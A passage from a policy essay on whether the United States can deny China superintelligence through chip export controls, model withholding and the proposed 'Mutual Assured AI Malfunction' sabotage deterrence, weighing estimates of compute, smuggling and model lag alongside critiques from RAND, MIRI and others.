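| Soviet bloc under CoCom | Mostly | No | Mostly | Varied | A lag in electronics, but no fixed ceiling |
| South Korea and Taiwan | Yes | Yes | Yes, after American pressure | Yes | No bomb |
| China after 1959 | Yes | No | Yes, once Moscow withdrew | Yes | A bomb in about five years |
| Iraq after 1981 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Close to a bomb by 1991 |
| Pakistan | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Tests in 1998 |

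China is the most informative case. It was poor, had lost its only major supplier, and faced a very difficult technology. It built a nuclear bomb anyway because it was large, had capable scientists and wanted one badly. Five cases can't prove much, but they suggest that the target's strength and determination matter more than the other conditions.

The historical record gives little reason to think that an embargo alone would stop China for good if its leaders decided that they had to have superintelligence, though they may not have decided that. China is now far richer than it was in 1964 and trains huge numbers of engineers. It does not rely on the United States for its defence, as South Korea and Taiwan did, and unlike the Soviet Union it trades with most of the world.

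The supply of chips is better suited to an embargo, because embargoes work best on something a programme needs and can't replace. Rivals then have to withhold only that input, whereas if it had substitutes they would have to withhold those too. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that five companies, from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, make the vast majority of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment. CoCom never had such a narrow bottleneck to work with. Trained models are harder to withhold, because a follower can steal one, distil one or download one with open weights.

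America's allies are less united than they were during the Cold War. CoCom's members shared a fear of the Soviet Union and had a committee where they could argue. Even so, a CIA paper noted that when their interests diverged, the unanimity rule let any one of them paralyse the system. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* contrasts the consensus Washington maintained then with its weakening alliances now. With only five companies to control, the United States needs fewer allies than it did in 1950, but it still needs the Dutch and the Japanese.

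An embargo on the most advanced chipmaking machines could also hold for longer than a ban on access to AI models. China would need many years to learn to make the machines, whereas America's lead in models is seven months, which leaves hardly any time for a ban to take effect.

All this assumes that the denying state has a use for the time it gains. Braut-Hegghammer asks what end a delay serves, and recommends following any attack with an effort to address the target's own fears. With AI, the purpose may be to win the race during the delay. Mallaby recalls the head of a leading AI company telling him a few years ago that leaky export controls would be good enough, because the United States needed to slow China down for only three or four years and then the race would be over. Robert Johnson thought an attack on China would gain slightly more time than that. In 1964 the delay wasn't worth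 a war, since China would have built the bomb in the end and the United States had no plan to do anything decisive before then. The company head was betting that superintelligence would be decisive within the delay, but Mallaby has come to doubt it, because law firms, factories and armies take a long time to put even a brilliant AI to work.

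## Can China be denied the chips and models it would need?

Denying China superintelligence would mean withholding both advanced chips and the American models that Chinese developers copy. The United States has restricted China's access to chips much more successfully than its access to models. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet its best models are only about seven to nine months behind the best American ones.

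### Who controls the supply of chips

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's advanced AI processors. According to Stanford HAI (2026), Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures other companies' designs, makes most of the chips in AI data centres. TSMC uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for it. ASML has never shipped one to China. Each processor also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to keep it supplied with data, and most of these come from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung.

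China has its own companies for most of these steps, but they lag behind. Huawei designs AI chips, SMIC prints them and CXMT makes memory. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to expose the same layer of a chip several times to get fine detail, which is slow and expensive. Epoch AI finds that SMIC's best process fits half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

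American policy therefore limits China's access to both finished chips and the equipment used to make them. Controls on chips alone would achieve little for long, because China could use imported equipment to make its own.

### How a licence rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, lists products by their technical features and requires a licence to send them to certain countries or customers, or for certain uses. The foreign direct product rule extends this requirement to some goods made abroad. A chip from a Taiwanese factory can need an American licence if the factory used American technology to make it, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses American technology.

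BIS issued its latest major rule in November 2026, to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they can't import. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The same applies if the headquarters or parent company is in another country under an American arms embargo.

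"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick for AI compute, scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s, far below the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a leading model. Linked data centres count together towards the limit, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading chips across them. An operator that takes on large Chinese customers later also needs a licence.

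The weak point is that the seller has to report only what it "knows". If a Chinese company rents through a convincing front company in a third country, the seller may have nothing to report.

### From the first controls to the latest

The October 2022 controls, issued three weeks after Sullivan's speech, covered chips above a set performance level and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower chips just under the limit, and the Commerce Department tightened it in October 2023. In December 2024 the department added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. The Biden administration's last step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

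President Trump has been less consistent about selling chips to China. In April 2025 his administration required a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. It lifted the restriction in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from Chinese sales. In December Trump allowed sales of the stronger H200 in return for a 25% share of the revenue. A rule of January 2026 let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers did. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, calculate that this could allow sales of 2 million chips.

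Beijing restricted imports of the H20 after Washington lifted its own export ban, and in January 2026 it told Chinese companies to buy H200s only when necessary. American officials still approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, a House committee said in November 2026, according to a Reuters headline on the Council on Foreign Relations website. Not all of those chips were necessarily delivered.

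The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's announcement (2026) called the products "super intelligence" chips, although the rule covers ordinary AI hardware. The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies operating there. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. The same document formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, eighteen months after Washington stopped enforcing it.

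### How much compute China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips. Another Epoch AI estimate puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Smuggling probably explains much of the difference.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines a count of diverted chips from court cases and press reports with a separate estimate of sales on the Chinese black market. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. For example, journalists counted at least 136,000 processors imported by Megaspeed, a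 Singapore company that Nvidia supplied, and Nvidia could find about 86,000 of them. Some of the missing 50,000 may never have reached China.

China's own factories can't yet make up for the ban. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire calculated that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, assuming Huawei doubles its chip output in 2027. Anthropic cites these figures. Epoch's more recent estimate is similar. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, but Nvidia's chips are so much more powerful that Huawei's output amounts to just under 4% of Nvidia's (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million). The Hudson Institute cites an estimate of 1 to 2%, which compares Huawei with all American production.

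Even that output depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of it before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch expects them to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it with in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

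Huawei's chips are also hard to use for training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them with help from Huawei engineers, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years.

### How far behind Chinese models are

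On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing institute, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

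In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models at web design but was far behind them at hacking. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, having beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing the visible parts of websites. UK AISI and CAISI tested whether it could turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In 41 tasks, it never managed to run its own code on the target, whereas the best American models did so in 20 on average.

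The two most recent estimates suggest opposite trends. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warned in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Both could be right, since a 3% gap in test scores can take months to close when scores are near the top of the scale. A lag of seven to nine months is the most reasonable estimate for general ability, though it covers only models that companies have released.

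### Why so much less compute costs so little time

Arithmetic explains a good deal of it. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that pace, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute has as much as the rival had just under two years earlier. Better methods shorten the lag further, because developers learn to get the same results from fewer chips. Let *R* be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, *g* the factor by which the follower's compute grows each year, and *e* the factor by which better methods raise the value of each chip. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after *T* years, where

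*T* = ln *R* / (ln *g* + ln *e*).

If *R* is 10, *g* is 3.3 and *e* is assumed to be 3, *T* is one year. A tenfold disadvantage in chips therefore means a lag of about a year if nobody copies anything.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, also helps Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic says Chinese companies open thousands of accounts under false names to collect an American model's answers in bulk. This saves them much of the cost of finding out what works. But the copying company still needs a fair amount of compute, and it can't collect answers that the American model refuses to give. Public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, which may be one reason Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than at web design.

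Chinese developers also learn from one another, because so many of them publish their models. According to Counterpoint Research, DeepSeek used its large R1 model to write out step-by-step reasoning, then trained six smaller open models on that reasoning, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama. The American company Thinking Machines has borrowed from Chinese models too, basing the design of its Inkling model largely on DeepSeek's and using training data from an earlier version of Kimi. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones in the first months of 2026. A Chinese developer who lost all access to closed American models would therefore still have strong open models to study.

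Chinese companies have also had more compute than the chips inside China provide. According to Anthropic, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. This was generally legal until November 2026 because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

Finally, Chinese developers may be able to spend a larger share of their compute on training than American companies, which need huge numbers of chips to serve their customers. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

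Nobody has measured how much each of these matters. The November rule will partly test this. If BIS enforces it and rented compute was important, the lag should grow during 2027.

### Holding back the strongest models

American companies can also withhold their best models from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model can combine software flaws into attacks. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared China to people sharpening swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun".

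Withholding a model stops Chinese hackers from using it and Chinese developers from distilling its answers, while the company that built it can still use it to develop the next one. If American companies did this routinely, the published lag would understate their real lead.

A company that withholds a model gives up most of the revenue, though, and hospitals or banks outside the chosen group can't use it to find their own weaknesses. Withholding also works only until a Chinese company builds something comparable without help. If Chinese developers matched Mythos Preview after the usual seven to nine months, they would do so between November 2026 and January 2027, although having nothing to copy should slow them down. A withheld model could also be stolen, since its weights, the numbers that training produces, fit on a few hard drives.

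The diffusion rule had created an export-control category for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The November 2026 rule abolished that category, so whether to withhold a model is now largely up to the company that made it.

### Should America sell any AI chips to China?

McGuire and Anthropic want to keep the ban and close the gaps in it. They argue that China can't make enough good chips itself, so any that America sells add to its supply. The H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. Anthropic also wants tighter limits on older lithography machines and their maintenance, because SMIC depends on both. Anthropic's case is strongest on computing power, where China's shortage is well documented. Executives at leading Chinese companies say a lack of chips is holding them back.

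The Trump administration sees sales as a way to win market share for American companies, and stresses that the chips sold to China are older ones. Phillips-Robins, who advised the Biden administration's commerce secretary, and Tan accept that aim but would let Chinese companies buy only chips no better than those China already makes in large numbers. They would also cap total sales so that the United States keeps about eight or nine times as much compute as China. They estimate that the current ratio is between 9 and 12 to 1. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1.

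If the world has 17.1 million H100-equivalents, as Stanford HAI estimates, and Epoch's estimates of each country's share are right, the United States has roughly 12.3 million and China 1.7 million. Suppose that in a year American compute grows by a factor of 3.3, to 40.6 million, and China adds only Huawei's 880,000. The American advantage would rise from 7 to 1 to about 16 to 1. If China also bought 2 million H200s, which match H100s in raw processing power, and the United States had that many fewer, the advantage would be about 8 to 1. So large sales needn't shrink the American advantage, but they would give up most of the increase, and China's compute would grow by a factor of 2.7 instead of 1.5.

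Enforcing a ratio requires knowing how much compute China has, and estimates vary widely. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, the administration expected Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research company SemiAnalysis said 800,000. Based on Epoch's range and the American total above, uncertainty about smuggling alone means the present ratio could be anywhere between about 4 to 1 and 8 to 1.

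Others think the controls defeat their own purpose. Paul Triolo, who analyses Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, argues that they gave Chinese companies a new reason to buy from Huawei and SMIC. Epoch's analysis lends this some support, describing how Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips find faults in the software and help to fix them. Brookings warns that extending chip controls to third countries, as Washington has now done, would achieve little except isolating American companies from the world market.

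The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours the controls, replies that Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington did. Events in 2025 and 2026 support that reply, since Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H20s and H200s that America offered. China had also been spending heavily on chipmaking for years before October 2022. The controls have probably strengthened Huawei's position at home, but a shortage of memory and inadequate lithography now limit its output, rather than a lack of demand.

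The case for the controls therefore depends partly on when superintelligence arrives. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If that is right and superintelligence arrives before then, the case is stronger. If superintelligence is 15 years away, the United States may have helped to create an independent Chinese industry that it can no longer influence.

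### China's means of denial

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the powerful magnets in motors, hard drives and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some foreign carmakers soon had to stop production lines. In October it announced much wider rules that resembled American export controls. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, and officials would have reviewed uses in advanced chips or military AI case by case. Beijing suspended these rules for a year after Trump and President Xi met at the end of the month.

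Withholding rare earths is a poor way to stop an American AI project, because the industry needs only small amounts, companies can stockpile them, and other countries can eventually open mines and refineries. But rare earths do give Washington a reason to soften its chip controls. In *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026), the Associated Press reported that Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The remote-access rule came out as Trump was leaving for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi during what the AP called a fragile trade truce. Several bills in Congress would make the controls harder to relax, for instance by letting Congress review chip licences or by requiring exported chips to be tracked. Chip controls are now part of the bargaining with China, so they are less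 reliable as a permanent barrier.

Beijing also limits exports of its own AI. Since 2020 it has required licences to export some technologies, including recommendation algorithms like TikTok's, and in January 2026 it opened a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models private. American companies that build on open Chinese models would be worse off without them, but China can't keep the United States from superintelligence by withholding models that are behind American ones.

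### Taiwan

China could do far more damage to American AI by cutting off Taiwan. Because AI compute has been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, most of the chips in use at any time are less than a year old. If Taiwanese production stopped for a year and nobody could replace it, the United States would end the year with about 30% of the compute it had expected. That is an upper limit on the damage, since TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona and other foundries could take some of the work.

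The chip controls make a blockade of Taiwan slightly more attractive to Beijing. China can't legally buy the best AI chips that Taiwan makes, so it would lose fewer of them than America would. A blockade would also let Beijing disrupt an American superintelligence project without attacking the United States itself.

But AI chips are a small share of the chips Taiwan makes, and China buys a great many of the others. Epoch estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to a semiconductor supply shock. A blockade would also risk war with the United States. China's leaders would have to value slowing American AI very highly to accept both the economic damage and the risk of war, and most of their published plans suggest that they don't.

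### A longer lead or a fixed line?

The controls have probably kept the American lead larger than it would otherwise be. China has excellent researchers and plenty of electricity, and a shortage of compute seems to have held its developers back more than anything else. But the lead has averaged seven months since 2023 and is now seven to nine months, so the controls seem to have kept it from shrinking without widening it much. They have leaked throughout that time, and stricter enforcement, together with less distillation, could plausibly produce a lead of more than a year.

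A ratio preserves America's lead but does not hold China below a fixed level of compute. Under Moolenaar's ratio of 10 to 1, once America had 123 million H100-equivalents, China could have 12.3 million, as many as America has in the calculation above. At the recent pace, American compute would reach 123 million in only about two years.

A total ban would slow China more but would not stop it. The table uses the earlier formula to show how long China would take to build a model that needs 10 or 100 times its present compute. It again assumes that better methods triple the value of each chip every year. Growth of 1.5 times a year is roughly what China could achieve in 2026 from Huawei's output alone.

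| Yearly growth in China's compute | Model needing 10 times its present compute | Model needing 100 times its present compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 12 months | 24 months |
| 1.5 times | 18 months | 37 months |
| None | 25 months | 50 months |

Even with no new chips, China would cross the first line in about two years and the second in about four. These estimates depend heavily on how fast methods improve. If finding better methods takes compute, as Anthropic argues, being cut off from American chips and models might slow China's improvement. If the value of each chip only doubled every year, China would need 40 months instead of 25 to cross the first line without new chips.

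But China will have new chips. On Epoch's optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia would still be far ahead, since it may make nearly 100 million in 2028. However, Huawei's 2030 output alone would provide about as much AI compute as Stanford HAI counted in the whole world. If a dangerous system needed no more than that, the controls would have delayed China by only a few years, however large the American lead had become.

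## Would the threat of sabotage hold a rival back?

Export controls slow a rival down whatever its leaders decide, but Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on the threat of sabotage to change their decisions. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in a March 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI.

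### The argument for MAIM

The proposal is based on two fears a government would have if a rival were close to superintelligence. A rival that kept control of it might be able to disarm and dominate everyone else. If the rival lost control, the AI could threaten every country, including the rival's allies. A government that can't accept either outcome has a reason to sabotage the project, even at some risk of war.

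Suppose Chinese leaders think an American project has a 50% chance of letting America dominate China and a further 10% chance of escaping control, and that they consider both outcomes about as bad as a major war. Doing nothing then carries a 60% chance of disaster. If sabotage were certain to work, it would be the better choice as long as its chance of starting a war was below 60%. If it had only a 50% chance of working, that limit would fall to about 43%. But if the leaders put the chance of domination at only 5%, the limit for sabotage with the same 50% chance of success would be about 8%.

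American leaders could reason the same way about a Chinese project. If each side can stop the other, neither should waste money on a bid for dominance.

The threats escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains that escalating slowly gives the other side a chance to back down at each step and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough.

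Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* summarises two policies that accompany MAIM. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other irresponsible users. Competitiveness means keeping one's own AI industry strong enough that nobody else reaches superintelligence first. States could therefore continue competing under MAIM, as long as none of them rushed to achieve dominance.

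The proposers also think something like MAIM will happen whether or not anyone adopts it. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they expected it to "become the default regime" as governments recognised the danger. They reason that today's AI projects depend on a few huge data centres, which powerful states can watch and damage. They also ask states to keep these data centres vulnerable, for instance by not hiding or fortifying them. If they are right that MAIM will happen anyway, the United States can't simply opt out, but if they are wrong, following the proposal would mean choosing to leave its most valuable industry exposed.

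### Is there a clear line?

Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. In short, a state must set a clear line, be able to detect when a rival crosses it, and make a threat that is effective and believable, and the rival must be better off complying.

Hendrycks draws the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. By the bottleneck formula, research can go at most ten times as fast once AI does 90% of the old work, 20 times as fast at 95%, and 100 times as fast at 99%. Most of the danger could therefore come with the last few percentage points of automation. A rival would have to detect these from outside, though even METR's study from inside Anthropic left a wide range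 of possible speed-ups.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. They note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. They concede that a line as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but think governments could start with a rough one and clarify it through talks or, if necessary, minor sabotage.

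That is a fair answer to the demand for a precise line, but it doesn't solve the slicing problem. A nationwide blackout is unmistakable, even if the threshold for punishing it is vague. But companies automate a little more of their research every month because it is profitable, and no single month's change looks like an attack.

Abecassis also worries that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. If those projections are wrong, the two would draw the lines earlier, with a wider safety margin. Abecassis wants earlier lines in any case, such as the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres, because both are much easier to see than a change in who does the research. But a threat to start a fight over an ordinary-looking data centre is harder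 to believe than one over a nearly finished superintelligence, and earlier lines would mean giving up some of the benefits of AI.

### Could a rival see it crossed?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival's progress is hard to monitor. Spies can count chips and data centres, but an important advance may come from a better algorithm. DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that needed far less hardware than they expected. Progress may also come in bursts, and each country has many laboratories to watch, often with several sites. An agent who steals documents to find out how far a rival has got also looks the same as one who steals them to catch up.

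Attacking a harmless project could be disastrous, and so could failing to stop a dangerous one. Suppose that one project in 20 is dangerous, and that an intelligence service identifies 90% of the dangerous projects but also raises the alarm about 5% of the harmless ones. Slightly more than half of its alarms would then be false. A government that attacked at every alarm would therefore hit harmless projects more often than dangerous ones. If it waited for certainty instead, it might act too late.

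Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments would be tempted to attack anyway, but a government that has promised to act on its suspicions and prepared the means will find it harder to hold back when an alarm is doubtful.

The proposal's remedy is inspection, which a state would obtain by threatening to sabotage a rival that refused it. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat applies only to dangerous projects and the state can't tell which projects are dangerous without inspectors. The state could instead use a threat unrelated to AI to make the rival admit inspectors, but governments tend to resist such blackmail.

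### Could sabotage stop a project?

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading AI projects are easy targets. These projects need billions of dollars of hardware, housed in buildings too big and too hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the chip supply is easy to disrupt. Protecting all this would take years and money that a racing country would rather spend on research.

Their critics accept much of this but doubt that the damage would stop a rival. Abecassis notes that developers can go back to an earlier saved version of a model, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that they can rebuild data centres or move the work elsewhere. In the war games Abecassis has attended, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other, and both carried on more slowly. He had not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even strikes halt AI development in a game, though he admits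 the sample is small. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller add that there would be hundreds of targets, and that neither country could hit them all in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

Sabotage that only partly succeeds might not deter a rival, because the prize is so large. Sabotage lowers *p*, the chance of winning, in the earlier formula for an attacker's expected gain. If a government values superintelligence at 100 times the cost of the project, the project is worth pursuing until *p* falls below 1%. Abecassis therefore thinks MAIM would also have to threaten wider punishment, which makes war more likely. He acknowledges that governments dislike losing big investments and might give up sooner than this calculation implies.

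Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to build superintelligence whatever the consequences. The rival would have to spend money on protection, it might avoid the riskiest methods, and its refusal to back down would reveal its intentions. This answers the objection that only a threat certain to succeed is worth making. But it also lowers the goal from keeping a rival below a capability threshold to slowing it down, which export controls already do with less danger.

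A delay can still matter when the lead is small. With an American lead of seven months, sabotage that delayed American companies by six months would leave them one month ahead. If American sabotage also delayed China by six months, both countries would reach superintelligence later and the lead would stay at seven months. The extra time might be valuable for safety research.

Sabotage might not hurt both sides equally, however. On the earlier estimates of each country's compute, an attack that disabled a million H100-equivalents would remove 8% of US compute or 59% of China's. China could do more harm by damaging the leading American project than by reducing total US compute, but it would have much less compute to spare in a long exchange of sabotage. Chinese leaders who knew this might hesitate to start one.

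### Would a government carry out the threat?

Sabotage is also an attack on another country, which might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination later than nuclear war now. Missile strikes would be riskier still. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China seems to have no long-range missile that Washington could recognise in flight as non-nuclear.

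The United States could make the threat even less believable by promising massive retaliation and protecting its data centres. US leaders might also think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that norms will change. Few people in 1930 would have believed that peace could rest on the ability of two countries to destroy each other. When Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", Hendrycks and Khoja replied that those words describe the bid for dominance, and that stopping such a bid is self-defence. Many people might agree, but an American president deciding how to respond to a strike on Texas or Virginia would care more about the strike than about China's justification.

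Norms about attacking data centres may be changing. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. Governments now know that data centres can be military targets. But the war had already begun, so the attacks are poor evidence that a state would start a war over AI.

Both governments would also have to believe that superintelligence was coming and would be decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI or prepare to disrupt it, and that Chinese analysts are as alert as American ones. That seems right about spying and preparation, but political leaders would have to be convinced before they ordered an attack. Delaney warns that Chinese scepticism about language models could let an American superintelligence take Beijing by surprise. In 2026, Mazarr judged that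 neither government was yet thinking the way MAIM assumes.

### What would a rival gain by complying?

A threat deters only if the other side is better off giving in. Rehman and his colleagues argue that MAIM may not meet this condition, because a government that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose rival sabotages it. Either way it has no superintelligence, so it might as well try to build it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the wider response to harm a defiant government more than the loss of its project would, but that response reintroduces the risk of war.

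The alternative is to make compliance more attractive. Delaney thinks a Chinese government worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably also accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for Washington to slow down. Promises about the more distant future are harder to believe. The United States could promise never to use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government, and could even train its models to refuse to help, but nobody could make it keep that promise once it had a decisive advantage.

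A state that complies also has to be safe from sabotage, which is hard to ensure if nobody knows who carried out an attack. Wildeford and Delaney had objected that the victim might not be able to identify the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on this, since sabotage disables a project whoever is responsible. That is true of the damage, but they also want early sabotage to serve as a warning that a rival has crossed a line, and the rival can't tell from an anonymous attack whose line it crossed. A country that had kept to the rules and then suffered an unexplained failure at a data centre might well conclude that the other side had broken them.

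### How likely is MAIM to work?

Delaney reduces the case for MAIM to three claims, each of which assumes the ones before it, and puts a number on each. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

| Claim | Delaney's confidence | A main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
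| China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | 60% | China fears escalation |
| The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | American projects might continue in protected sites |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that the description is correct and that sabotage or the threat of it keeps the United States from building superintelligence alone. They also imply a 17% chance that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down. That needn't mean all-out war, but MAIM would lead to an open-ended confrontation in about two cases for every three in which it works.

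Delaney leaves open whether MAIM is desirable. The answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how hard it is to keep control of superintelligence, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than an American-led one. Someone might accept some risk of war to get a long delay if they expect people to lose control without one, but they have little reason to if they think control will be easy.

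### Who would attack whom?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine when the race might tempt a state to go to war. They say the decision would depend on the kind of power shift the state expects, how well an attack would work, what the state would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. They conclude that the chance of war is low in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

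If they are right, the usual account of MAIM is wrong about who would attack. The country in second place, currently China, would have the most reason to fear a strike. It would then have a motive to hide and protect its AI projects before the United States reached AGI, and the visibility MAIM requires would disappear.

This analysis finds that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025), who quotes the finding in *Import AI 430*, sees a trap for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI might become could make war more likely. The same trap applies to MAIM, because its threats are believable only if leaders think superintelligence would be decisive, and those leaders are also the most likely to attack.

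The paper and the MAIM proposal give opposite advice about data centres. Burdette and Demelash would disperse, harden and duplicate them, so an attack would achieve less. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see hardening as a drastic escalation. Both could be right at different times, because well-protected data centres discourage attacks once they exist, but building them gives a worried rival a reason to strike before they are finished. Building them would take years, so starting before anyone thinks superintelligence is close seems much safer than starting in a crisis.

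### Proposals for strikes in 2026

The idea of preventive action moved closer to official policy debate in August 2026, when CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration. Stokes urged Washington to study how it could stop China from reaching AGI first, whether by diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack or, in extreme cases, military strikes on data centres. He wanted agencies to start working out what intelligence would justify such steps, and acknowledged that strikes could lead to a general war.

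William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called the idea of striking data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness". The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) recorded the proposal in a public database of AI incidents and hazards.

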